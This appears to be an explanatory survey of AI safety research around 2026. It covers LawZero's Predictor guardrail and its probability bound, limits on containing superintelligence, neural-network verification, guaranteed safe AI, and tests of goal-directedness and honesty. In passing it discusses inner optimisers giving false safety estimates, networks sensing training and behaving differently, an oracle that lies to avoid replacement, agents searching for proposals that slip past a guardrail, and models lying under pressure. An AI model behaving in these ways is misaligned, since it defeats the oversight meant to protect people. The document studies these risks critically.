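Bengio and colleagues require the training process, but not the finished network, to have this symmetry, because random errors in the network would almost certainly break it. They add that the requirement is difficult to check by observing a system's answers.

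### The bound

The theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if, according to the ideal posterior, releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than A_safe. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Training favours accurate networks over random ones, and the bands separate that effect from any tendency to favour dangerous networks over harmless ones with the same loss.

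R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's adjustable numbers are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction in any band. Write *D* for the event that the Predictor is dangerous, *B* for a band, and *P*ₜ for probabilities after *t* steps of training. Then

*P*ₜ(*D*) = Σ *P*ₜ(*D* | *B*) *P*ₜ(*B*)

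≤ Σ C_bad *P*₀(*D* | *B*) *P*ₜ(*B*)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ *P*ₜ(*B*) = C_bad × R_shell.

The first line adds up the danger over all the bands. The second applies the limit on what training can do. The third replaces each initial fraction with the largest one. The probabilities of the bands sum to one, so they drop out.

If R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁶. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1, so even a training process that always produced a dangerous Predictor could satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the limit C_bad is granted, and say neither R_shell nor C_bad is directly computable in practice. The proof is correct, but it gives no reason to expect safety unless there are separate grounds for thinking that both numbers are small.

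The paper offers a fallback for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. It argues that, with enough training, the Predictor will be confident when the posterior is not on a shrinking share of questions, for example by reporting a risk below 1 per cent when the posterior puts it above 2 per cent. But this argument assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people typically ask. Even if the share becomes tiny, the overconfident answers to a billion questions may include one about an irreversible experiment.

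### One cause behind many errors

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. Their example is a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved messages to each of them, or 10,000 wrong approvals in total. If each error occurred in one Predictor in 100, independently of the others, the fraction of Predictors that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The paper presents this calculation as an illustration and says that the theorem does not assume independence.

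Without independence, the figure does not indicate how large R_shell is. A kitchen scale that reads 10 grams light will underweigh all 10,000 parcels, so multiplying 10,000 small probabilities together would not show how common such scales are. Similarly, a network uses the same adjustable numbers to answer every question. Suppose one Predictor in a million consistently underrates emotional dependence as a form of harm. It might approve all 10,000 messages, in which case R_shell would be at least about one in a million, however accurate the other Predictors were.

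An inner optimiser would be an especially worrying common cause, because a single ability to plan could produce all the false safety estimates that served its objective. The common cause doesn't have to involve a goal, though.

An appendix to the paper makes the sparsity argument without multiplying probabilities. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow of fixed length, with one coordinate for each possible question. In the simplest version, every direction is equally likely among Predictors with the same loss. Suppose 1 per cent of the coordinates matter for *H*, and a Predictor is dangerous if those coordinates account for at least 5 per cent of the arrow's squared length. With 10,000 coordinates, the appendix's formula puts the dangerous fraction at no more than about 2 × 10^−90. With 100 coordinates, the upper bound rises to 13 per cent.

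If a network's errors on different questions are mostly correlated, they could vary in far fewer independent directions than there are possible questions. The astronomical number of questions would then support the argument less than it seems to. Bengio and colleagues concede that the sparsity could disappear if harmful errors lie along directions that many equally accurate networks share.

They answer the objection about a common cause by arguing that the theorem applies wherever the errors come from, since R_shell counts all dangerous Predictors. They then argue that a hidden planner's strategy would have to either appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could read it, or produce a consistent pattern of wrong safety estimates, which training penalises. They accept that some of what a network represents may never appear in words, so they don't claim to have solved the problem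 of eliciting latent knowledge.

The penalty could be very small, though, because the logarithmic loss hardly penalizes understating tiny risks. If releasing an answer would raise the risk of a disaster from one in ten million to one in 100,000, and the Predictor missed the increase, the guardrail would release the answer. If one training question in 100 concerned safety, making the same error on all of them would add less than 0.000001 to the average loss. The paper requires training to include a minimum share of safety questions, but the designers would also need an objective that penalizes this kind of understatement much more heavily. And because the data don't contain the true risk of a disaster that has never happened, training could catch the error only if it conflicted with the Predictor's other answers.

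C_bad has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because nothing in the training score directly favours dangerous Predictors, but training might favour them indirectly. Suppose that in some band one random Predictor in a million is a general planner, and one planner in 1,000 has a harmful objective. The dangerous fraction starts at 10⁻⁹. If training reaches low losses most easily by producing planners, so that half of the trained Predictors in the band are planners, the dangerous fraction rises to 1 in 2,000. C_bad is then at least 500,000, even though training did not reward any consequences.

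The paper allows that this kind of accidental correlation could arise through features such as capability and coherence. It predicts a modest effect, but critics who think that hard questions require goal pursuit would expect a large one, and the theorem can't show which view is right.

One of LawZero's own experiments makes a hidden mechanism slightly easier to imagine. According to LawZero's *Research*, a list of its papers, Fornasiere and colleagues altered the internal activity of ordinary language models while the models read a sentence. The models could usually identify the sentence afterwards, often perfectly. After seeing examples, they could also distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique sometimes used in training that randomly switches off parts of a network. A network might therefore have an internal signal that it was in training, whatever question it was answering. The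 experiment doesn't show that any network uses such a signal to behave differently.

### Harms outside the theorem

The sparsity argument applies to harms that require many wrong safety estimates or very large errors. If a laboratory asks one question about an irreversible experiment, a single wrong approval may be enough to cause harm. At the chatbot example's error rate, the relevant probability would be 1 in 100 instead of 10^−20,000. Some of the risks that matter most to humanity may also require only one wrong approval.

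The definition of danger also relies on the ideal posterior. If the posterior gives a real hazard too low a probability, a Predictor that releases the hazardous answer doesn't count as dangerous, so the bound doesn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues treat the posterior's accuracy on such hazards as a separate question from their theorems. Their 2024 harm bounds partly accounted for the possibility that an improbable theory is right, but the 2026 guardrail relies on the posterior's overall estimate.

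LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper's argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It says the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agentic systems built on the Predictor. The paper also leaves out groups of interacting Predictors and attackers who tamper with the prior or the training data.

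According to the same press release, there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is plausible for deception, since an accurate Predictor can't systematically mislead people about harm. But it is false for misuse, because a more accurate answer about how to alter a virus is also more useful to someone who wants to kill people. LawZero acknowledges elsewhere that its training doesn't make the Predictor virtuous. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no motivation to follow that principle.

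The people who write the description of *H* therefore have to supply the moral judgement. Bengio and colleagues say that a description able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think an imperfect description is good enough because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. That seems reasonable when people are asking ordinary questions, but it is less reassuring when the guardrail screens proposals from an agent that keeps searching until one passes.

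### Tests, critics and the state of the project

Bengio and colleagues propose two tests that could refute their assumptions. In the first, researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them into narrow bands by loss, and use adversarial search to look for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would show that R_shell was not small. In the second, researchers would label some networks as dangerous and check whether features visible during training, such as the curvature of the loss, help to identify them. If they do, training could be concentrating on dangerous networks by accident, and C_bad might be large.

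Failing to find dangerous Predictors would prove much less, as the paper acknowledges. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a billion are dangerous, researchers would need to draw about three billion Predictors at random and find none dangerous. The draws would also have to come from bands of low loss, where random networks almost never fall. The paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. Such experiments are realistic for very small networks, where they could at least test whether errors with a common cause are rare enough for the argument to hold.

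Outside critics have mostly addressed the 2025 proposal. Some objected that a predictor which ignores its own existence would describe the world slightly wrongly, leaving out its computers and its readers. The 2026 design largely resolves this by letting the Predictor forecast the effects of announcements. Others argue that a system can't learn cause and effect unless it acts. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together, and no number of such records would show whether banning ice cream would prevent drownings. But the training data can include past experiments, and the scaffold can arrange new ones. The objection is stronger as a prediction about competition, since a laboratory whose AI freely chooses its own experiments may well learn faster.

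Critics also point out that a clever agent could fool a less capable Predictor about the purpose of its actions. Another worry is that someone who asks for a cure for cancer might receive a plan that begins with building an agent. The Predictor only returns probabilities, so someone else would have to suggest the plan, but if the Predictor truthfully reported that the agent would probably find a cure, that could encourage people to build it.

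*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Independent verification is valuable because LawZero's guardrail uses the same Predictor that produced the answer. A blind spot in the Predictor that leads to a harmful answer could also cause the guardrail to miss the harm.

As of December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor. Its list of papers included none in late November, but the list is incomplete, since it also omitted the July safety argument. In July NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding in September, and LawZero (2026) still described the Scientist AI as under development. The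 sizes of R_shell and C_bad for a large network therefore remain a matter of argument.

According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use will be as a guardrail that blocks other companies' AI systems from taking actions it judges too risky. This could be valuable, but the theorem does not establish that a system combining the Predictor with an untrusted agent is safe. If LawZero adapts an existing language model to get a product ready sooner, the theorem's assumptions about random starting networks and contextualised training won't hold.

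## What can be proved about an actual program

The bound for LawZero's Predictor applies to the chance that training produces a dangerous network. After training, developers might hope to prove that the particular network they have is safe, as engineers sometimes do for railway software. No safety checker can work on every program, and several papers argue that this rules out such proofs. It doesn't, because developers only need a checker that works on their own program.

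### Why no checker works on every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice generalised this in 1953 to all non-trivial semantic properties of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, such as never giving a dangerous answer. Having fewer than 100 lines is not a semantic property, and anyone can check it by counting.

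*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies Turing's result to harm. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs another program T in isolation and, if T stops, does something that harms people. Suppose T looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. HaltHarm is dangerous if such a number exists and harmless if it doesn't, so a checker would have to settle a question that has been open since 1742. Because T can be any program, a checker that was right about every version of HaltHarm could decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, and they conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

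The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but not one that sometimes returns "not proven". Such a checker could return "not proven" for HaltHarm, and a cautious developer would run only the programs it approved. Alfonseca and colleagues knew that people verify programs this way, but they thought it useless for superintelligence because it works only on restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that doesn't follow from the theorem.

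*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building AI out of parts already proven safe, using only operations that preserve safety. An ordinary neural network always stops, since it does a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input is 20 bits long, somebody could test all million or so possible inputs, but with 1,000 bits there are about 10^301, too many to test. Melo and colleagues suggest an easier method, a judge function that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee is then immediate, but somebody has to write the judge. The guarantee may also fail if a user runs the network in a loop, because the judge examines only one output at a time and the loop might never end. They would therefore limit the number of rounds.

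Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this isn't enough. He accepts that people can in principle check any one finite system, but compares the task to searching all of the about 10^44 positions in chess, which no computer could do. He also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite.

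The theorem about rewriting is Rice's theorem applied to changes in a program, and developers can get around it in the same way, by allowing only changes they can verify beforehand. The theorem hardly affects an oracle, because the developers can keep its weights fixed and check each new version before running it. Gumbau Mezquita counts any system that has stopped changing as narrow, but a fixed network could still answer questions on every subject. The comparison with chess is a better objection, since it applies to every network of useful size, fixed or not.

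### Advice that both sides can read

Even a perfect proof about the oracle's program would not establish the use claim. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* models an oracle that both a defender and an attacker can consult. The attacker's only goal is for the defender to lose, and the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender.

A guard can watch one of two warehouses each night, and a burglar will break into one of them. The goods in the big warehouse are worth 3 and those in the small one are worth 1. The guard's safest strategy is to choose at random, watching the big warehouse with probability 3/4. Her average loss is then 0.75, whichever warehouse the burglar picks. If an oracle publishes this strategy, the burglar can easily work out his own. He wants the guard's average loss to be the same whichever warehouse she watches, so his probability *q* of robbing the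 big one must satisfy 3*q* = 1 − *q*, which gives *q* = 1/4.

Neither of them needs an oracle for a problem this small. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which options are worth using, and the defender's best strategy gives that away. The attacker then only has to solve some linear equations. The paper proves that, for nearly all games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, an oracle can't meet all of these conditions:

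- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker work out his.
- Both of them get the same advice.

The result matters only if the attacker couldn't have found his strategy without help, and that depends on a standard but unproven conjecture about how hard such games are.

This does not necessarily leave the guard worse off, because her strategy limits her average loss to 0.75 even if the burglar knows what it is. But some games are terrible for the defender however well she plays. If the attacker is designing a virus and the defender has no vaccine, he may need only to hold her to the best result she can guarantee.

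Developers can get around the theorem by vetting users, or by encrypting the advice so that only the defender can read it. The use claim then depends on how well developers can tell the defender from an attacker.

The paper also gives an example in which an oracle that tries to help the defender makes things worse for her. She is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an oracle, he launches a minor attack and her payoff is 2. Now suppose an oracle knows her strength and can prove it publicly. When she is strong, the oracle announces this, the attacker stays away, and her payoff rises to 3. But when the oracle is silent, the attacker can infer that she is weak, so he launches a major attack and her payoff is −10. Her average payoff is then −3.5, so she would do better if the developers had bound the oracle to silence in advance. This is another reason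 to want a fixed selection rule, even for an oracle that is on the user's side.

### Verifying a neural network

A neural network consists mostly of simple operations, so a program can calculate limits on its output without trying every input. A common operation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and returns

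*y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − *x*),

and we want to prove that *y* is never more than 1.5. The quantity 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − *x* lies between 0 and 1, and so does its ReLU. Adding the upper limits gives *y* ≤ 2, which isn't good enough. The limit is too high because it assumes that both terms can equal 1 together, although this would require *x* to be 1 and 0 at once.

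The remedy is to split the input range at 0.5 and repeat the calculation on each half:

| Range of *x* | ReLU(2*x* − 1) | ReLU(1 − *x*) | Limit on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |

Every *x* falls in one of these ranges, so this proves that *y* ≤ 1.5. The true maximum is 1, which a verifier can also prove if it tracks formulas as well as limits. When *x* is at least 0.5, neither ReLU changes its input, so *y* = (2*x* − 1) + (1 − *x*) = *x*, which is at most 1. If somebody claimed that *y* never exceeds 0.9, the verifier could refute the claim with the counterexample *x* = 0.

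The leading verifiers combine these techniques by passing linear formulas through the network to get limits, then splitting the problem wherever the limits are too loose. The difficulty is that each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10^15.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools can verify neural networks. Thirteen tools competed, and the main track contained 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182, mostly within time limits of a few minutes or less.

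Some of these problems concern real safety, such as those about small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, and a typical requirement is that it must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In many other problems, the task is to determine whether an image classifier will give the same answer if every pixel changes very slightly. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems only one pixel can change, so a network's size is a poor guide to how difficult its problems are. Transformers, the family that includes language models, are harder to verify. The competition's two main examples have only about 70,000 parameters each, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow.

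The 94 per cent success rate doesn't measure how verifiers would do on a network chosen at random, because tool makers proposed many of the problems, and a problem set entered the main track only if at least half the participants voted for it. Six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be easy to verify give a better indication. He gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, and it failed to settle 2,994. One classifier labelled 84 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but the verifier could certify its answer under small changes to the image for only 66 per cent.

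The systems in the competition that come closest to answering questions are two sentence classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier then labels. The verifier tries to prove that the label is the same at every point in a box containing several paraphrases of the sentence. Such a classifier could help screen questions for an oracle, but the proof doesn't cover the language model, and a clever paraphrase might fall outside the box.

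Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that people would have to trust only the checker.

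### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Most of these proofs cover small regions around particular inputs. A proof about everything a network does needs a way to avoid checking every input separately. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs by first working out how the network gets its answers.

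They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so they could test each network on all of them. On average the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The researchers then looked inside and found a simple method. The network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies whatever it attends to most. They used this explanation to prove lower limits on accuracy with far less calculation:

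| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The middle proof offers an excellent trade-off, since it needs about four million times less calculation and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof reduces the calculation by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points. The explanation of the network isn't exact, and a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. If a network has 100 unexplained terms of size 0.1, they might add up to 10 in the worst case, although independent random terms would usually add up to about 1. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key challenge, and it would presumably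 be worse in a network with many layers.

Later researchers extended the method to networks that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related algebraic operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have to write the proofs by hand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a measure of how good an explanation is, which may be their best use at present.

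A guarantee about average accuracy would also be weak protection against an oracle that answers honestly except when an honest answer would lead to its replacement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposes a more ambitious programme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof can also put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

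Suppose an AI controls the drain of a tank that must never hold more than 100 litres. According to the world model, at most 2 litres flow in each minute, and an open drain lets out 3. The verifier proves that the AI opens the drain whenever the tank holds more than 90 litres. A tank with 90 litres or less can reach at most 92 in the next minute, and a fuller tank loses at least a litre, so a tank that starts with no more than 100 litres will never hold more. If the controller is a small network, the verifier can prove that it opens the drain above 90 litres in the same way as it proved that *y* ≤ 1.5.

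In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme along these lines led by Dalrymple. It aimed first at particular fields, such as electricity grids, rather than general question-answering. In 2026 the nearest working examples of the whole scheme are still small. The verification competition included control tasks much like the tank, with two to six variables. The tasks' designers built the equations of motion into networks of a few thousand parameters, so that a verifier could check the controller and its surroundings together. Nobody appears to have done anything comparable for a general-purpose language model.

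Critics object that people can't specify either the world model or the safety requirement. A proof that a tank won't overflow can be valid, yet the tank may still overflow if a pipe bursts and adds 5 litres a minute that the model didn't include. A proof can also give a false sense of precision. If it limits the risk of disaster to one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the world model leaves out something important, the real risk could be as high as about one in 1,000. The requirement "causes no catastrophe" is even harder to specify than the behaviour of a pipe. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof that a system meets its specification helps only with verification.

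Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities, as the tank's does when it leaves the inflow open between 0 and 2 litres. Engineers can monitor the real tank and switch to a simple backup if the inflow goes outside that range. Supporters also say that engineers don't need to define catastrophe for a particular machine, because "no more than 100 litres" is enough. Finally, they argue that AI could do much of the work of writing models and proofs, provided that people or simple programs check the results. There is already some evidence for this. A team at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write a new verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck came second in the competition and solved 3,108 problems, with no wrong answers on record.

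These replies are convincing for tanks and perhaps for electricity grids, but much less so for a general oracle, whose answers affect the world through the people who read them. Its world model would have to predict what a finance minister does after reading a forecast, and any range of possibilities narrow enough to prove anything would be too narrow to trust. Replacing the mathematical specification with a description in words, as LawZero does, avoids some of this difficulty, but the guarantee then depends on a neural network's estimates of harm.

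Proofs can be useful without verifying the oracle if it is asked only for answers that come with their own proof. If an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list correctly, the oracle can return the program with a formal proof, and a small, well-tested checker can examine the proof, so the engineer doesn't need to trust the oracle to be honest about the sorting. This is probably the safest way to use an untrusted oracle, but it works only for questions whose answers have a formal definition, so a government can't use it to ask about the risks of an experiment.

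### Which of the eight properties developers can specify

Bounded affordances are the easiest property to specify. For example, developers could require the oracle's process to write one whole number between 0 and 100 to a screen and do nothing else. They can prove that the ordinary code around the network meets this requirement, whatever the network calculates. Such proofs are possible at a useful scale. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof assumes that the hardware works as specified, so a faulty memory chip could still break the bounds.

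A selection rule fixed in advance can also be specified. Developers could prove that their code always reports the smallest set of answers that satisfies Heitzig's condition, given the network's estimates of how people will respond. They could prove that a guardrail withholds every answer whose estimated harm is above the threshold, and that the access system rejects anyone without a valid key. None of these proofs would show that the network's estimates are right.

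Disinterest is harder to prove, although part of it can be stated formally. The competition's new specification language can express properties that compare several runs of the same network. Developers could use it to require that changing a sentence about who will read a report never shift the probability by more than one percentage point. But they would have to decide which sentences should make no difference. For example, engineers who will lose their funding if a valve fails inspection have a motive to hide a crack, so this threat to their funding is evidence about the valve. An oracle that took it into account might be reasoning well. Even if developers had a perfect list of irrelevant sentences, today's verifiers couldn't handle a large language model.

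Calibration can be specified for a fixed set of questions with known answers, much as Gross and colleagues specified accuracy, but not for questions people will ask in the future. Honesty can't be specified yet, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "best estimate" that works for large networks.

The remaining properties cannot be fully proved because they depend on too much outside the program. Disclosure of consequences depends on what a reader would consider important, resistance to conversion depends on everything an outsider might build, and usefulness depends on what other people's agents are doing. Developers can prove small parts of these properties. For instance, they can prove that the server never sends the weights over the network, but an employee could still carry a copy out on a disk.

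## Tests of behaviour

Nobody can yet prove that a large network is honest or disinterested, but testers can question it and compare its answers. To test whether it is disinterested, they need a behavioural definition of goal-directedness, so that they can specify in advance what would count as evidence against it. Researchers have proposed at least two such definitions, which differ on whether a thermostat is goal-directed.

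### Changing what an action brings about

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay where it was even if the pipe were wider and the water flowed round it.

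"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. These figures swap if somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, or if instead the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. By the paper's definition, a mouse that learns of either change and starts choosing left is an agent.

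A thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a network trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once its weights stop changing, but the training process is. By this standard, the petrol-station planner is an agent only together with the tuning that keeps it profitable. If the company moved its petrol stations and stopped the tuning, the planner would keep sending drivers past the old sites.

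A question-answering system built on a language model is harder to classify. Its weights may be fixed, but testers can describe a new situation in the prompt and see whether its answers change. For example, they could give it the same inspection data about a valve many times, telling it in half the runs that the report will be filed away and in the other half that a verdict of "sound" will save the project's funding.

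A threat to funding could itself be evidence that engineers have hidden a crack. To prevent this, the testers can add that somebody tossed a coin after the inspection to decide what the report would be used for. The coin toss has no connection with the valve's condition, so if the system understands the set-up, a consistent difference between its reports in the two halves of the test is evidence that it is not disinterested.

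The test must avoid questions like the one about the petrol shortage, where the forecast can affect the outcome. An honest forecast should change if drivers start to react differently to announcements, so an honest oracle would look like an agent. The valve question avoids this problem because the report doesn't affect whether the valve is cracked.

Testers can also apply the definition to the training process. They could train several copies of a small network in a setting where answers have one effect, and several more where answers have the opposite effect. If training never responds to consequences, as LawZero intends for its Predictor, the two groups should differ only by chance.

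### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it pursues that outcome helps to predict its actions. The measure is based on what the system does, not on what it would do if things were different.

The calculation begins with a set of imaginary systems that pursue the outcome with different degrees of competence. Each is as random as it can be while still achieving its level of success. The tester picks the imaginary system that best predicts the real one and compares its predictions with blind guessing. With *k* possible actions, the score for one decision is

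average of ln(probability given to the action taken) − ln(1/*k*).

If a mouse walks towards visible cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the direction the mouse takes is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A thermostat that always does the right thing to keep a room at 20 degrees also scores 0.69, although it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

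A hypothetical oracle inspects valves and answers "sound" or "unsound", and the answer "sound" brings in funding. The table gives its score under each of two possible goals.

| Oracle | How often it answers "sound" | Score for funding | Score for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right; half the valves are sound | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Also passes 60% of unsound valves; half the valves are sound | 80% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
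| Always right; 80% of the valves are sound | 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The slanted oracle in the second row gets a higher score for funding than the honest one in the first, as it should. But the honest oracle in the third row gets the same score as the slanted one, because it inspects better valves. The last column distinguishes these two, but only if the testers know which valves are sound. If they don't, they can reverse the consequence, so that answering "unsound" brings the funding, and see which oracle changes its answers. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from accidental patterns like this one.

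A system provably scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. This is reasonable as a definition, but it means that testers can't learn whether an oracle pursues funding by running it in a laboratory where its answers don't affect funding. The test only works if the answers do affect funding, or if the system at least has reason to treat them as if they did.

Another theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an oracle that can affect next year only through what happens tomorrow must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next year. Testers looking for long-range goals can therefore start with short-range effects.

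The score also depends on which outcomes the testers think of. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score if the goal tested is to produce those outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be pointless. But an oracle pursuing a goal the testers had not thought of might score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore used a program to search through many possible goals. In a small simulated world, the search gave a score of about 26 to a player that moved at random 10 per cent of the time, and less than 0.1 to one that did so 90 per cent of the time. The search can miss the best-fitting goal, so its result is only a lower limit.

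*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. There may be no objective way to decide whether a system has goals, but testers can still get definite answers to narrower questions, such as whether an oracle's reports on valves change when funding depends on them. Testing for disinterest requires questions of this kind.

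### Effort towards a given goal

A system might do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these with the ratio

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Stacking two blocks at random might give a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could reach 18 cm by using all its skill but reaches only 17 cm, the ratio is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm over random stacking out of a possible 3 cm.

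In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a simulated set of three, four or five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent per reading. To find out how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers first tested it on only estimating the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 choices of tower, using height estimates with errors the same size as the model's.

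The tests covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, usually with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell clearly short of full goal-directedness, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short by so little that it might be chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the ratio probably reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

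These results offer limited reassurance about tool AI because the experiment measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. We would therefore expect a low ratio from a model with no goals, but also from a model with a different goal. Far more capable models have since replaced the eight tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected the behaviour of the agent it tested, which makes it harder to infer a goal from what a system does.

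### Telling lies from mistakes

A test of honesty has to compare what a system reports with its own best estimate, not with the truth. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this by asking a model about the same fact in two ways. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact. Separately, they ask about it three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

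A model might write in a press release, for example, that the American poverty rate was below 5 per cent in 2020, when it was 11.4 per cent. The claim is a lie if the model answers "about 11 per cent" whenever it is asked neutrally, but an honest error if it answers "4 per cent". Ren and colleagues count evasive answers separately from lies.

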